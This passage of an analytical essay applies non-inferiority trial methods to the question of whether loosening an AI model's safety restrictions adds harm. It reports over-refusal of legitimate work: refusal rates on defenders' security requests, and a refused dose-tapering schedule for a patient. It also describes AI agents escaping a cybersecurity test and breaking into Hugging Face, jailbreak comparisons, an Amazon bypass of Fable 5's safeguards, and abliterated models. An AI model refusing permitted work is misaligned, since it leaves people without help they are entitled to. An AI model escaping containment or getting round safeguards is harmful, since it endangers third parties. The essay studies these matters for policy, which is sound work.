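- The endpoint is whether a session contains an event on a written list of harms.
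- The summary measure is the difference in harmful sessions per 10,000.

The fifth part is the handling of *intercurrent events*. These happen after treatment begins and change what the later measurements mean, or whether they exist at all. A patient may stop taking the drug, for example, or add another one. In an AI study the most important intercurrent event is a refusal, because a refused user may rephrase the request, give up or finish the job with another company's model. ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each gives a different estimand:

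| Strategy | What the study does with a refused user who switches to another company's model |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Counts the user's harmful events wherever they happen, since switching is one result of using the strict configuration |
| Hypothetical | Estimates what would have happened if no other model had been available |
| Composite | Counts the refusal itself as a bad outcome |
| While on treatment | Counts harmful events only up to the switch |
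| Principal stratum | Looks only at users whom the strict configuration would refuse, and compares their outcomes under both |

A developer that relies on its own logs can't see what users do after they leave, so it ends up using the while-on-treatment strategy, even if unintentionally. ICH advises particular care with this strategy when the intercurrent event is more common under one treatment than the other, as refusals are by design under the strict configuration.

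An analyst can also easily misapply the principal-stratum strategy by comparing the people whom the strict configuration refused with those whom the light one refused. The light configuration refuses only the most extreme requests, so these are different groups of people, and much of the difference between them would have nothing to do with the restrictions.

### Comparable quantities

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply similar reasoning to red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to see whether it will misbehave. Researchers often compare the share of attacks that succeed against each of two systems and conclude that one is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues say this comparison requires *conceptual coherence*, meaning that the quantities the two rates estimate must be meaningful to compare. They give the example of a trial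 that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one, which would be an invalid comparison even with a very large sample.

One published AI paper compared two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers sampled 392 answers to each harmful request for the first jailbreak and picked the most promising one, but generated only one answer per request for the second. Sampling more answers can by itself raise the success rate. If each answer has just a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

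The same thing could happen with harm rates if different teams keep the two counts. Suppose the strict figure comes from an audit that includes damage from refusals (65 sessions), and the light figure comes from a misuse team that logs only the shared kinds of harm (46). Even if both counts were accurate, the 90% interval for the increase would run from −1.8 to −0.1 per 10,000, as if loosening the restrictions had reduced harm.

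The comparison is coherent even if only one configuration can cause some of the harms on the list, as long as the analysts apply the same list to both groups. A trial comparing surgery with pills, for example, counts deaths on the operating table, although pills can't cause them.

That leaves the question of whether the list fits the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a treatment with better survival might still not be "superior" if it has bad side effects. In the same way, a coherent comparison of harm rates might leave out harms that most people would expect a claim of "no more harm" to cover. (They also require the counts to be valid measurements of the chosen quantity, which is a separate problem of detection.)

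### Three counting rules

Analysts could reasonably use any of three lists of harms:

- *Shared harms* includes only the kinds of harm that both configurations can produce.
- *Misuse and malfunction* includes everything harmful that users do with the AI's help or that the AI does by itself, whether or not both configurations can produce it.
- *All harm* also includes damage that results from refusing legitimate work or doing it badly.

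With the same method as before and a margin of 1 per 10,000, the results are:

| Counting rule | Strict | Light | Increase per 10,000 | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harms | 40 | 46 | 0.30 | −0.46 to 1.06 | Inconclusive |
| Misuse and malfunction | 40 | 46 + 30 = 76 | 1.80 | 0.91 to 2.69 | Clearly worse |
| All harm | 40 + 25 = 65 | 46 + 30 = 76 | 0.55 | −0.43 to 1.53 | Inconclusive |

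For misuse and malfunction, the standard error is √(40 + 76) ÷ 200,000, or 0.54 per 10,000. The p-value for equal rates is about 0.0008, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The lower end of the interval is slightly below the margin of 1 per 10,000, so the study has shown a real increase but hasn't quite shown that it reaches the margin. Under the all-harm rule, the standard error is √(65 + 76) ÷ 200,000, or 0.59 per 10,000, and the p-value is about 0.35.

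The shared-harms rule is useful for checking whether a change has side effects. An engineer who removes a cyber filter may want to know whether the model has also become more willing to help with fraud, and counting the attacks the filter used to block would obscure the answer. But the rule would also suit a developer that wants to defend loosening restrictions, since it gives the smallest increase in harm of the three rules.

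But it can't show that loosening is harmless, because it leaves out the harms that the restriction exists to prevent. The increase in total harm has three parts:

total increase = increase in shared harms + light-only harms − strict-only harms

For misuse and malfunction, the increase is 6 + 30 − 0 = 36 sessions. The shared-harms rule counts only the 6, so it leaves out 83% of the increase.

The shared-harms rule also penalises restrictions for working well, because it counts the attacks a filter stops only if the filter misses at least one. If the strict configuration had let one of the cyberattacks through, that kind of attack would be a shared harm, all the attacks would count, and the comparison would be 41 against 76.

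Regulators, insurers and possible victims of attacks have reason to prefer counting harms from misuse and malfunction. This count covers what the AI helped to do to people, and analysts can usually find the evidence in the AI's answers and actions. They can also check whether a harm really occurs only in the less restricted configuration by sending the same request to the strict one.

Anthropic had similar priorities for Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" (unrelated to the statistical margin). The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It acknowledged that this would frustrate legitimate users but considered that an acceptable tradeoff.

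Counting only misuse and malfunction gives a perfect score to an AI that refuses everything, even though failing to help can also cause harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. An imaginary adviser that always recommended doing nothing gave advice that could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst AI model tested. More than 80% of the severe errors came from leaving out something the patient needed. A count of harmful recommendations alone would have missed most of these errors and ranked the do-nothing adviser as the safest.

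### Harm from refusing legitimate work

The best-known case of a restriction hindering a defender comes from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. AI agents broke into its systems between 9 and 13 July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

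The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. Using the model, Hugging Face did in hours what it says would usually take days, and the attack data never left its own systems.

This looks like a near miss if a harmful event requires actual damage, but it probably counts as a harmful event if the definition includes delay during an emergency. The disclosure doesn't attribute any damage to the refusals, and OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun its reconstruction when the two companies' teams connected. A smaller company without the hardware to run a large model could have fared much worse.

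The same incident is also evidence of harm from too few restrictions. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), OpenAI had switched off the models' safety guardrails for the test. This was an internal test, not a customer product, but a full count of harm would have to include both the break-in and the blocked investigation. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

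The chipmaker Nvidia cited the incident when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which argues that defenders need powerful models they can run and control themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open access might well help attackers more in areas where attackers have a strong advantage. Their dispute was about downloadable models rather than access levels, but it has the same form as the one about 30 attacks and 25 refusals. Nvidia expects blocking defenders to cause more damage than helping attackers would, while Amodei thinks the reverse could easily be true in some areas.

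Stricter filters also harm biology researchers, though more slowly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many would be harmless. After it loosened the filter in August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

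If Fable's filter delays a medicine by sending a biologist's request to Opus 5, the harm may appear in patients years later, and no analyst could trace it to a session. So even the all-harm rule will probably undercount the harm that strictness does in research. Whether the filter counts as harmful at all also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic says that the alternative to a very broad filter was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The biologist has lost nothing compared with having no Fable, but has lost the stronger model compared with having Fable without the filter.

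Refusals are much easier to count than the damage they cause. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that students had sent to AI models while defending live systems in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of all the requests and 43.8% of those about system hardening (making a system more difficult to attack). They refused more often when students said they had permission, perhaps because attackers make the same claim. The models dated from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. Campbell and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should measure the effect on defenders as well as the help given to attackers.

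But a refused request isn't necessarily a harmful event. If the strict configuration wrongly refused someone in 1% of its 200,000 sessions, adding those 2,000 refusals to the 40 harmful sessions would make almost any looser deployment look safer. Under the all-harm rule, analysts should count a refusal only if it led to damage that the light configuration would have prevented. They can send the refused request to the light configuration and see whether the answer would have helped. They then have to judge whether the user would have acted on it in time, which is much less certain.

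*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) shows how an evaluation can score both types of harm. Gringras, a doctor, wrote 60 medical scenarios in which safety training was likely to conflict with good care. In one, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded answers, Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but it gave one every time when a psychiatrist asked.

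Each answer got one score for saying something dangerous and another for leaving out something important. Opus averaged 0.16 out of 3 on the first and 0.79 out of 4 on the second, although Opus was also the evaluator. Gringras chose the scenarios to provoke this conflict, so the scores don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Harm by omission was hard to spot. A second AI judge found none in 87% of the answers where the detailed evaluation found some.

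### Severity weights and combined outcomes

So far every harmful session has counted equally, whether it involved a minor scam or an attack on a hospital. This makes the measure a *combined outcome*, which is researchers' term for one that pools several kinds of event. Pooling gives them more events to work with, but frequent mild events can hide a change in rare severe ones.

Suppose that in another pair of configurations, again with 200,000 sessions each, the strict one produces 400 mild events and 2 grave ones, while the light one produces 380 mild events and 8 grave ones. The totals are 402 and 388, so the light configuration looks slightly safer even though it produces four times as many grave events.

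An obvious solution is to give grave events more weight:

| Weight of one grave event (a mild one counts as 1) | Strict total | Light total | Light compared with strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 402 | 388 | 3% lower |
| 4 | 408 | 412 | 1% higher |
| 10 | 420 | 460 | 10% higher |
| 100 | 600 | 1,180 | 97% higher |

The light configuration has 20 fewer mild events and 6 more grave ones, so it causes more total harm if a grave event counts for more than about 3.3 mild ones. Medical evaluations have used weights of about this size. Gringras multiplies omission scores by up to 4.0 for emergencies and by 1.0 for cases where caution is the right answer. Those weights may suit medical advice, but a 4-to-1 ratio would be far too low for comparing a rude answer with help in making a biological weapon.

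Very large weights cause a different problem, which is that the less serious events add almost nothing to what the study can show. At a weight of 100, the ten grave events account for about 99% of the statistical variance in the difference between the totals, even though there are 780 other events.

The definition of a harm category can matter as much as its weight. The EXCEL trial compared stents with bypass surgery for heart disease, using a combined outcome that included heart attacks. Either procedure can injure the heart muscle, and specialists disagree about how much injury should count as a heart attack. Stone, in *How should procedure-related myocardial infarction be defined, and does it matter?*, calls this a "make or break" decision that may determine whether a study is positive or negative. An AI developer has similar discretion over whether a half-finished exploit counts as a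 grave event.

Anthropic has proposed a way to grade jailbreaks that could inform such definitions. The grade depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily other people could find the technique. These criteria measure the danger of a technique rather than the damage from a particular session, so analysts would still need a scale for that damage.

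It is better to test each category of severe harm separately, with its own margin. The light configuration passes only if it passes every test, so a fall in rude answers can't make up for a rise in help with weapons. Each test can use the usual 5% level, because a configuration that is unacceptable in any category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

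The disadvantage of separate tests is that an acceptable configuration will fail more often. If there are five independent categories and each test has an 80% chance of passing when the light configuration is acceptable, it will pass all five only 33% of the time. Grave events are also rare, so individual tests will often be inconclusive. A split of 2 to 8, for example, has a p-value of about 0.11. But a separate test at least shows that the study has too little evidence about grave harms, whereas the combined total of 402 against 388 looks reassuring.

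### When refused users go elsewhere

An attacker refused by one model may get the same help from another. Because of this *displacement*, a configuration's own harm rate can differ from its effect on harm in the world. Suppose half of the 30 attacks that the strict configuration would block would happen anyway with another company's model. The light configuration still has 76 harmful sessions, but 15 of the blocked attacks would have happened under the strict one too. Loosening the restrictions then adds 21 cases of misuse and malfunction to the world instead of 36.

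Displacement can also change the result under the all-harm rule. The strict total counts 25 refusals where the user didn't find an adequate substitute in time, so it already accounts for help from elsewhere, but the count of 30 attacks in the light total doesn't. To treat the two sides alike, analysts would add the 15 displaced attacks to the strict total, raising it to 80, compared with 76 for the light configuration. The upper bound on the increase is then about 0.83 per 10,000, and the light configuration passes. It would pass with as few as 12 displaced attacks. The developer can't see any of these attacks in its own logs, so the result would depend on an assumption about how many there are.

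How realistic the assumption is depends on what the attacker needs. After the Amazon bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models. Weaker models such as GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable 5's exploit for one of them. Blocking one model probably prevents very little harm when attackers need only this level of help.

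Open-weight models add to the alternatives. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a Hugging Face search for "abliterated", a term for models whose tendency to refuse has been removed, lists more than 8,000 models. The security company Mindgard took a week to get an open-weight Kimi model to produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons.

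Attackers have fewer substitutes for a frontier model. In explaining its biology filters, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities that they "could not find anywhere else". If that is correct, displacement for those requests is close to zero, and almost every attack that a looser configuration enables would not otherwise have happened. Displacement is therefore the weakest reason to discount harm from the most dangerous requests, at least until other models have the same capabilities.

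Developers also have reason to be careful with the argument that attackers could go elsewhere. If five companies each loosen their models because attackers could go to the other four, together they may create the availability that each cites. Strictness has a real drawback too. When a refused user moves to an open-weight model, the original company can no longer monitor the user, ban the account or learn from the attempt.

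Displacement can make a comparison misleading even when nobody cites it. ICH warns that groups in a non-inferiority trial can look more alike when patients take other medicines, for reasons unrelated to the treatments being studied. Likewise, if attackers in both groups do most of their work with an outside model, total harm will be similar regardless of what the restrictions do. Passing the test would then mean that the choice of configuration hardly mattered for these users, and the result might not hold for users who depend on the tested configurations.

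The harm that users do with each configuration is the better main measure, because the developer can observe it and is responsible for it. An estimate of the effect on the world is still useful to a government that cares about total harm, but analysts should present it separately and show how it changes with the assumed share of displaced attacks.

### Can prevented damage cancel an attack?

Under the all-harm rule, the light configuration adds 11 harmful sessions overall, with 6 more shared harms, 30 more attacks and 25 fewer cases of damage from refusals. If a developer reported only "an increase of 0.55 per 10,000", the report would be accurate, but few readers would guess that the increase included 30 additional attacks.

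Defenders can object that harm caused by a refusal matters as much as harm caused by assistance. A hospital that loses its records because an AI refused to help its security team is no better off than one that loses them to an AI-assisted attacker. Leaving out the first hospital favours the strict configuration, because nobody has to justify the harm that configuration causes. This is a good argument for counting the 25 cases as carefully as the 30, but a weaker one for subtracting one count from the other, for several reasons.

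The two configurations may cause harms of very different sizes. Anthropic accepted many false alarms in biology because it thought misuse there could be catastrophic, and preventing any number of ordinary delays would not make up for a pandemic. The two configurations also harm different people, and the victims of an attack gain nothing from someone else's faster incident response.

The count of harms from refusals also rests on weaker evidence. When the light configuration helps with an attack, the AI's answers record that help, but estimating the damage from a refusal requires judging what would have happened if the AI had answered. A developer that wants to loosen its restrictions has an incentive to overestimate that damage.

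Subtracting can also count the same benefit twice, because the margin may already be justified partly by fewer refusals of legitimate users. Subtracting the 25 prevented cases from the increase would then credit the light configuration for them again. Analysts who use the all-harm rule therefore need a margin that doesn't already allow for fewer refusals.

Someone still has to weigh the two harms against each other, even if they aren't added together. A government might reasonably accept 30 minor attacks to prevent 25 serious outages, but it can make that choice only if it knows both numbers and how severe the events were.

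A study of whether loosening restrictions causes "no more harm" should therefore use misuse and malfunction as its main count, with a separate test for each category of grave harm. This is closest to what most people would understand by the claim. The comparison of all harms can be a second estimand, with damage from refusals reported separately. The developer has to fix both before seeing the data. Otherwise, in this example, it could turn a clearly worse result into an inconclusive one just by changing the list of harms.

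## How much extra harm is too much?

The light configuration produced 76 harmful sessions in 200,000, and the strict one produced 40, counting both misuse and malfunction. The 90% interval for the increase runs from 0.91 to 2.69 per 10,000 sessions. The light configuration passes with a margin of 3 per 10,000, but the study is inconclusive with a margin of 1. With a margin of 0.5, the data are good evidence of an unacceptable increase, because the whole interval lies above the margin.

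Choosing the margin is a value judgement, so further analysis of the data cannot settle it. A developer can use statistics to estimate how likely a study is to rule out a given increase in harm, but still has to judge whether that increase is acceptable in exchange for fewer refusals to legitimate users.

One way to check a margin is to work out the trade-off it implies. Suppose loosening the restrictions spares legitimate users 100 wrongful refusals per 10,000 sessions. Anyone who accepts a margin of one extra harmful session per 10,000 then accepts that avoiding 100 wrongful refusals could be worth one extra harmful session. Many people would agree if the harm were a minor scam, but few would if it were an attack on a hospital.

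The people who choose the margin also rarely suffer the harm. A developer gains customers when it loosens a restriction, while the victims of fraud or a break-in usually have no say. This is a good reason for developers to publish and explain their margins, and for someone outside the company to set the margins for grave harms.

### Keeping part of a known benefit

Drug regulators have a well-developed method for setting margins. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, deals with trials that compare a new drug with an existing one because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. It defines two margins:

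- M1 is the entire effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo. A new drug that loses less than this still does some good.
- M2 is the largest loss of effect that is clinically acceptable. It can be smaller than M1 but never larger.

One of FDA's examples is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Its trial compared it with an older drug, streptokinase, which had reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points in earlier placebo-controlled trials, with a 95% lower bound of 2.1. M1 was the lower bound because the true benefit might have been smaller than the estimate. FDA required reteplase to keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points, or about one extra death for every 95 patients. The trial ruled out an increase in deaths of that size, and FDA approved the drug.

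To adapt this to AI, a developer can treat the strict safeguards as the existing drug and the absence of safeguards as the placebo. The benefit is the harm that the safeguards prevent. Suppose an earlier pilot recorded 100 harmful sessions in 100,000 without safeguards and 20 in 100,000 with the strict ones. Per 10,000 sessions:

benefit = 10 − 2 = 8

standard error = √(100 + 20) ÷ 100,000 = 1.095 per 10,000

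M1 = 8 − 1.96 × 1.095 = 5.85

M2 = (1 − share of the benefit to keep) × M1

The verdict on the 40-versus-76 comparison then depends on how much of the benefit the developer has to keep:

| Share of benefit to keep | Margin per 10,000 | Result for the light configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Any at all (M1) | 5.85 | Passes |
| 50% | 2.93 | Passes |
| 80% | 1.17 | Inconclusive |
| 90% | 0.59 | Shown to be too harmful |

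Requiring a light configuration to keep only half of the benefit would allow one with 90% more harmful sessions than the strict configuration. That configuration would pass even with the 95% interval that the FDA normally uses, which here has an upper end of 2.86.

The rule is so generous because the safeguards in the example work well. They prevent 80% of the harm, so half of what they prevent is large compared with what remains. If safeguards prevent a share p of the harm, and the light configuration gives up a fraction f of that benefit, then:

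light harm rate ÷ strict harm rate = 1 + f × p ÷ (1 − p)

Losing half the benefit of a treatment that prevents 20% of deaths raises deaths by an eighth. Losing half the benefit of safeguards triples the harm rate if they prevent 80% of harm, and multiplies it by about 50 if they prevent 99%. Developers with effective safeguards therefore need to keep much more than half of the benefit.

Some statisticians think regulators shouldn't use M2 at all. In comments on FDA's draft, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, called the choice of a fraction subjective and often poorly understood. It said M1 should be enough, because a drug that beats a placebo works. FDA kept M2, arguing that if it would be unethical to deny patients a treatment, it would usually also be unethical to replace it with one that loses most of the benefit. FDA also cited a 1995 policy statement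 that a new treatment should be as effective as existing ones if the disease is life-threatening, or contagious with serious consequences for others.

The FDA's argument is the stronger one for AI. Harmful AI sessions often hurt people other than the user, as a contagious disease does. Almost any loosening would also pass a test against M1 alone, because the light configuration would only have to prevent *some* harm.

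M1 is hard to estimate. The FDA warns that a benefit from past trials may not hold under new conditions. For example, the trials showing that drugs called ACE inhibitors reduce deaths from heart failure came before doctors routinely added beta blockers, so the drugs' benefit today is uncertain. This problem is worse for AI, which changes much faster than cardiology. A cyber filter prevents far more harm on a model that reliably writes exploits than on one that barely can, so an estimate from last year's model may be nearly useless.

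Developers also have good reason not to release a powerful model without safeguards just to measure M1. They could instead count the requests that the strict configuration blocks and estimate how many would have led to harm. If that estimate is too high, M1 will be too large and the margin too loose, and taking a lower confidence bound won't correct the error.

FDA says its guidance doesn't cover using non-inferiority trials to evaluate a drug's safety, but the European Medicines Agency's draft guideline on such trials lists "non-inferiority of risk profiles" among its subjects. For AI, the most useful part of FDA's method is probably its upper limit on the margin. A developer's margin should never exceed the amount of harm that the strict safeguards prevent.

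### A ceiling on extra events

A developer can also start from the total amount of extra harm that would be acceptable:

expected extra harm = increase in harm rate × exposure × average severity

margin = acceptable extra harm ÷ (exposure × average severity)

Suppose the light configuration will have 50 million sessions a year. A margin of 1 per 10,000 then allows up to 5,000 extra harmful sessions a year. If each one costs its victims $2,000 on average, the extra losses could reach $10 million. A regulator who would accept at most $1 million in extra losses would need to set the margin at 0.1 per 10,000, which allows up to 500 extra harmful sessions.

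This method is closest to what matters to victims, who care about the number and severity of harmful events, not the rate per session. It also shows when the acceptable increase is too small to test by comparing harm rates. Suppose a government would accept at most one additional attack on a power grid in ten years, a period covering 500 million sessions. The margin would be 0.00002 per 10,000 sessions, and no realistic study of live traffic could rule out an increase that small.

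For some outcomes, even a tiny margin may be unacceptable. European drug regulators have suggested that this may be true of deaths or irreversible injuries in some areas of medicine. With a margin of zero, a non-inferiority test becomes a test of superiority, and the developer would have to show that the light configuration is safer than the stricter one. A developer that can't show this needs a different kind of evidence, or should leave that restriction in place.

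The calculation of total harm has to allow for growth in use. Suppose the stricter deployment has 20 million sessions, with 2.0 harmful sessions per 10,000, and the less restricted one has 30 million, with 2.3 per 10,000. Harmful sessions rise from 4,000 to 6,900. Of the extra 2,900, 600 come from the higher rate on the original 20 million sessions and 2,300 come from the additional 10 million. A margin on the rate does not count those 2,300. Whether they should count against loosening the restrictions is debatable, since the additional sessions also help people, but a government that cares about total harm would want to know about them.

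A margin goes out of date as a deployment grows. One that allows five extra harmful sessions a year in a programme for a few hundred vetted specialists could allow thousands if the developer opens the programme to the public. The limit on extra harm must also apply to all the relaxed restrictions combined, because otherwise each one could add as much harm as the limit allows.

### Ratio limits

The remaining option is to limit the ratio of the two harm rates, for example to 1.5. A ratio limit requires no estimate of exposure or of harm without safeguards. FDA also notes that ratios tend to be more stable than differences when researchers compare populations with different background rates. But ratio and difference margins can permit very different amounts of harm:

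| Deployment | Strict harm rate per 10,000 | Sessions per year | Harmful sessions under strict | Extra allowed by a difference of 1 per 10,000 | Extra allowed by a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted specialists | 20 | 100,000 | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| Business product | 2 | 50 million | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Mass-market chatbot | 0.02 | 5 billion | 10,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| One grave harm in the business product | 0.0001 | 50 million | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.25 |

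The difference margin is misleading when exposure is huge. In the mass-market chatbot, a margin of one in 10,000 allows half a million extra harmful sessions a year, which brings the total to 51 times what it was before. The same margin is absurd for the grave harm, because it would allow an increase from one event every two years to about 5,000 a year.

Ratios are misleading when the baseline is near zero. If the strict configuration produces one harmful session and the light one produces three, a headline could report that harm has tripled. But the 90% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.45 to 20, so the data are compatible with harm falling by about half or rising twentyfold. Even with an accurate ratio, we wouldn't know whether the increase matters. Going from one event in a billion sessions to three is unimportant if the event is a rude answer, but possibly very important if it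 is help with a biological weapon.

A difference margin also becomes looser in relative terms if the strict rate turns out lower than the developer expected. At an expected rate of 2 per 10,000, a margin of 1 per 10,000 allows a 50% increase, but if the actual rate is 0.5 per 10,000, it allows harm to triple. To prevent this, the developer can set both a ratio and a difference in advance and require the light configuration to pass both tests. This works for fairly common harms, but for very rare ones a ceiling on expected events is better, even if the developer needs evidence other than observed harm rates to show that expected events will stay below it.

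### Longer shifts for resident doctors

American hospitals have tested loosening a safety rule in much the way an AI developer might. In 2011 the ACGME, which accredits medical training programmes, limited first-year resident doctors to 16-hour shifts. Supporters argued that tired doctors make mistakes. Critics replied that short shifts make training worse and force doctors to hand patients over to colleagues more often, which is also dangerous.

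Two large trials randomly assigned whole training programmes to standard or flexible rules. The FIRST trial, published in 2016, covered 117 general surgery programmes. The flexible rules waived the limits on shift length and the minimum time off between shifts. Within 30 days of surgery, 9.1% of patients in the flexible group and 9.0% in the standard group died or had serious complications. The upper end of the confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.06, which at these rates is an increase of about half a percentage point. The trial met its non-inferiority criterion, and in 2017 the ACGME largely reversed the 2011 limits.

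The second trial, iCOMPARE, covered 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015–2016. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) compared how much each group's 30-day death rate had changed since the previous year. The death rate fell from 12.6% to 12.5% under the flexible rules and from 12.7% to 12.2% under the standard ones, so the flexible programmes improved by about 0.4 percentage points less. The one-sided 95% upper bound for this difference was 0.93 points, just below the margin of 1 point.

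Silber and colleagues concluded that flexibility "did not adversely affect 30-day mortality". That claim is stronger than their result, which ruled out an increase of 1 percentage point or more, but not a smaller one. They did not show that the flexible programmes were non-inferior on 30-day readmissions or prolonged hospital stays.

The margin drew heavy criticism. Landrigan and Czeisler (2019), in *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*, called it unreasonable because it would allow the death rate to rise from 12.5% to 13.5%. Hopkins and Secrest (2019), in *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, calculated that 1 percentage point meant 2,646 additional deaths among the patients concerned, and nearly 80,000 a year if extrapolated to the whole country.

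These figures show how large an increase in deaths the researchers had agreed not to rule out. They are not forecasts, because a rule that truly raised deaths by 1 point would have only about a 5% chance of passing the test. Probably few members of the public would have called an increase of 80,000 deaths a year negligible if asked in advance.

Hopkins and Secrest also argued that the death rate was too blunt a measure. Supervisors, pharmacists and nurses check a junior doctor's orders, so most of that doctor's mistakes don't kill anyone. If junior doctors' work can affect only a tenth of the deaths, or 1.25% of patients, an increase of 1 percentage point would mean 80% more of those deaths. An AI study can have the same problem. If 38 of 40 harmful sessions under the strict configuration involve fraud and only 2 involve cyberattacks, a margin that allows 20 extra harmful sessions would allow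 cyberattacks to rise from 2 to 22.

They also argued that, because earlier research had linked long shifts to harm, the trial should have had to show that flexible rules were better, not just that they weren't much worse. And they objected that neither patients nor residents gave informed consent. Requiring proof of superiority seems too strict as a general rule, because it would rule out loosening restrictions for the sake of other benefits, such as better training. But the objection about consent also applies to AI developers, because the people they might harm are often not even their customers.

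The size of the margin may reflect how many programmes the trial could recruit. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* (Shea, Silber and colleagues, 2018), the trial's protocol, uses the 1% margin as an input to its sample-size calculation, which gave a requirement of 58 programmes. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of half a percentage point would have required about 230 programmes, and only 179 in the country were eligible. A trial of this design therefore could not have used a much tighter margin, even if the researchers had thought 1% allowed too many deaths.

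*WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)* (2026), the protocol for a newer Swedish trial, openly discusses this problem. The trial tests whether intensive care units can safely do fewer routine tests, with a margin of 3 percentage points for deaths. The protocol gives three reasons for this margin: earlier evidence makes a real effect near 3 points implausible, more sensitive safety measures should show problems before deaths rise, and a margin of 1 or 2 points would require a trial several times larger. It adds that hospitals are already cutting tests, so a better study may soon be impossible.

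AI developers could make all of these arguments, including the last, and stating them is better than leaving a margin unexplained. But feasibility only explains why a study can't rule out a smaller increase, not why the larger one would be acceptable. If the tightest feasible margin is too loose, the researchers can still report how large an increase they have ruled out, but they shouldn't call this evidence of comparable safety.

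A wide margin can even obscure a clear increase in deaths. *Use of Mortality as an Endpoint in Noninferiority Trials* (Hersh, Walter and Abberegg, 2019) identified four analyses in which significantly more patients died under the new treatment, but the result counted as "inconclusive" under the usual rules. This happens when the interval excludes zero but includes the margin, as in the 40-versus-76 comparison with a margin of 1. The developer in that example should say plainly that harm went up.

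A later review, *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, found no significant effect of shorter shifts on deaths in the randomised trials, but shifts of 16 hours or less were associated with 16% lower odds of death. Most of the studies were not randomised, and hospital care may have improved over the same years for other reasons. When the reviewers excluded studies that covered more than five years, the overall association between shorter shifts and fewer deaths disappeared for non-surgical specialties.

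### FDA's limits for diabetes drugs

The best-known safety margins set by a regulator are FDA's limits on cardiovascular risk from new diabetes drugs. In December 2008, after a controversy over whether the diabetes drug rosiglitazone caused heart attacks, FDA told companies to compare cardiovascular events in patients taking a new diabetes drug with those in patients taking a control treatment. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

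The 1.8 limit reflected how much a company could reasonably find out before selling the drug. It doesn't mean that FDA thought an 80% increase in heart attacks and strokes was acceptable. For a drug that has no effect on risk, a trial needs about 120 cardiovascular events to have a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit, and about 610 to have the same chance of meeting the 1.3 limit. Having two limits lets patients have new drugs sooner, but leaves several years of uncertainty about whether a drug moderately increases risk.

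Companies responded with very large trials. In one, SAVOR-TIMI 53 (2013), 16,492 patients received either saxagliptin or a placebo. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke was 1.00, with an upper bound of 1.12, so the drug easily met the 1.3 limit. But 3.5% of patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo, and the limit missed this important harm because heart failure was not part of the combined main outcome. Another trial, EMPA-REG OUTCOME (2015), found that empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38%, a benefit that researchers might not have discovered so soon without the FDA's requirement.

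In March 2020 FDA issued draft guidance that dropped both limits. The large trials had not shown that the new drugs increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. FDA instead proposed that companies collect broader safety data before approval, with at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug and minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with heart or kidney disease. An AI regulator could similarly set strict margins while little is known about loosening a type of restriction, then relax them if repeated studies find no increase in harm. It would have to be more cautious than FDA about applying old results to new products, since each new AI model can do things that the last one couldn't.

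### Margins chosen after seeing the data

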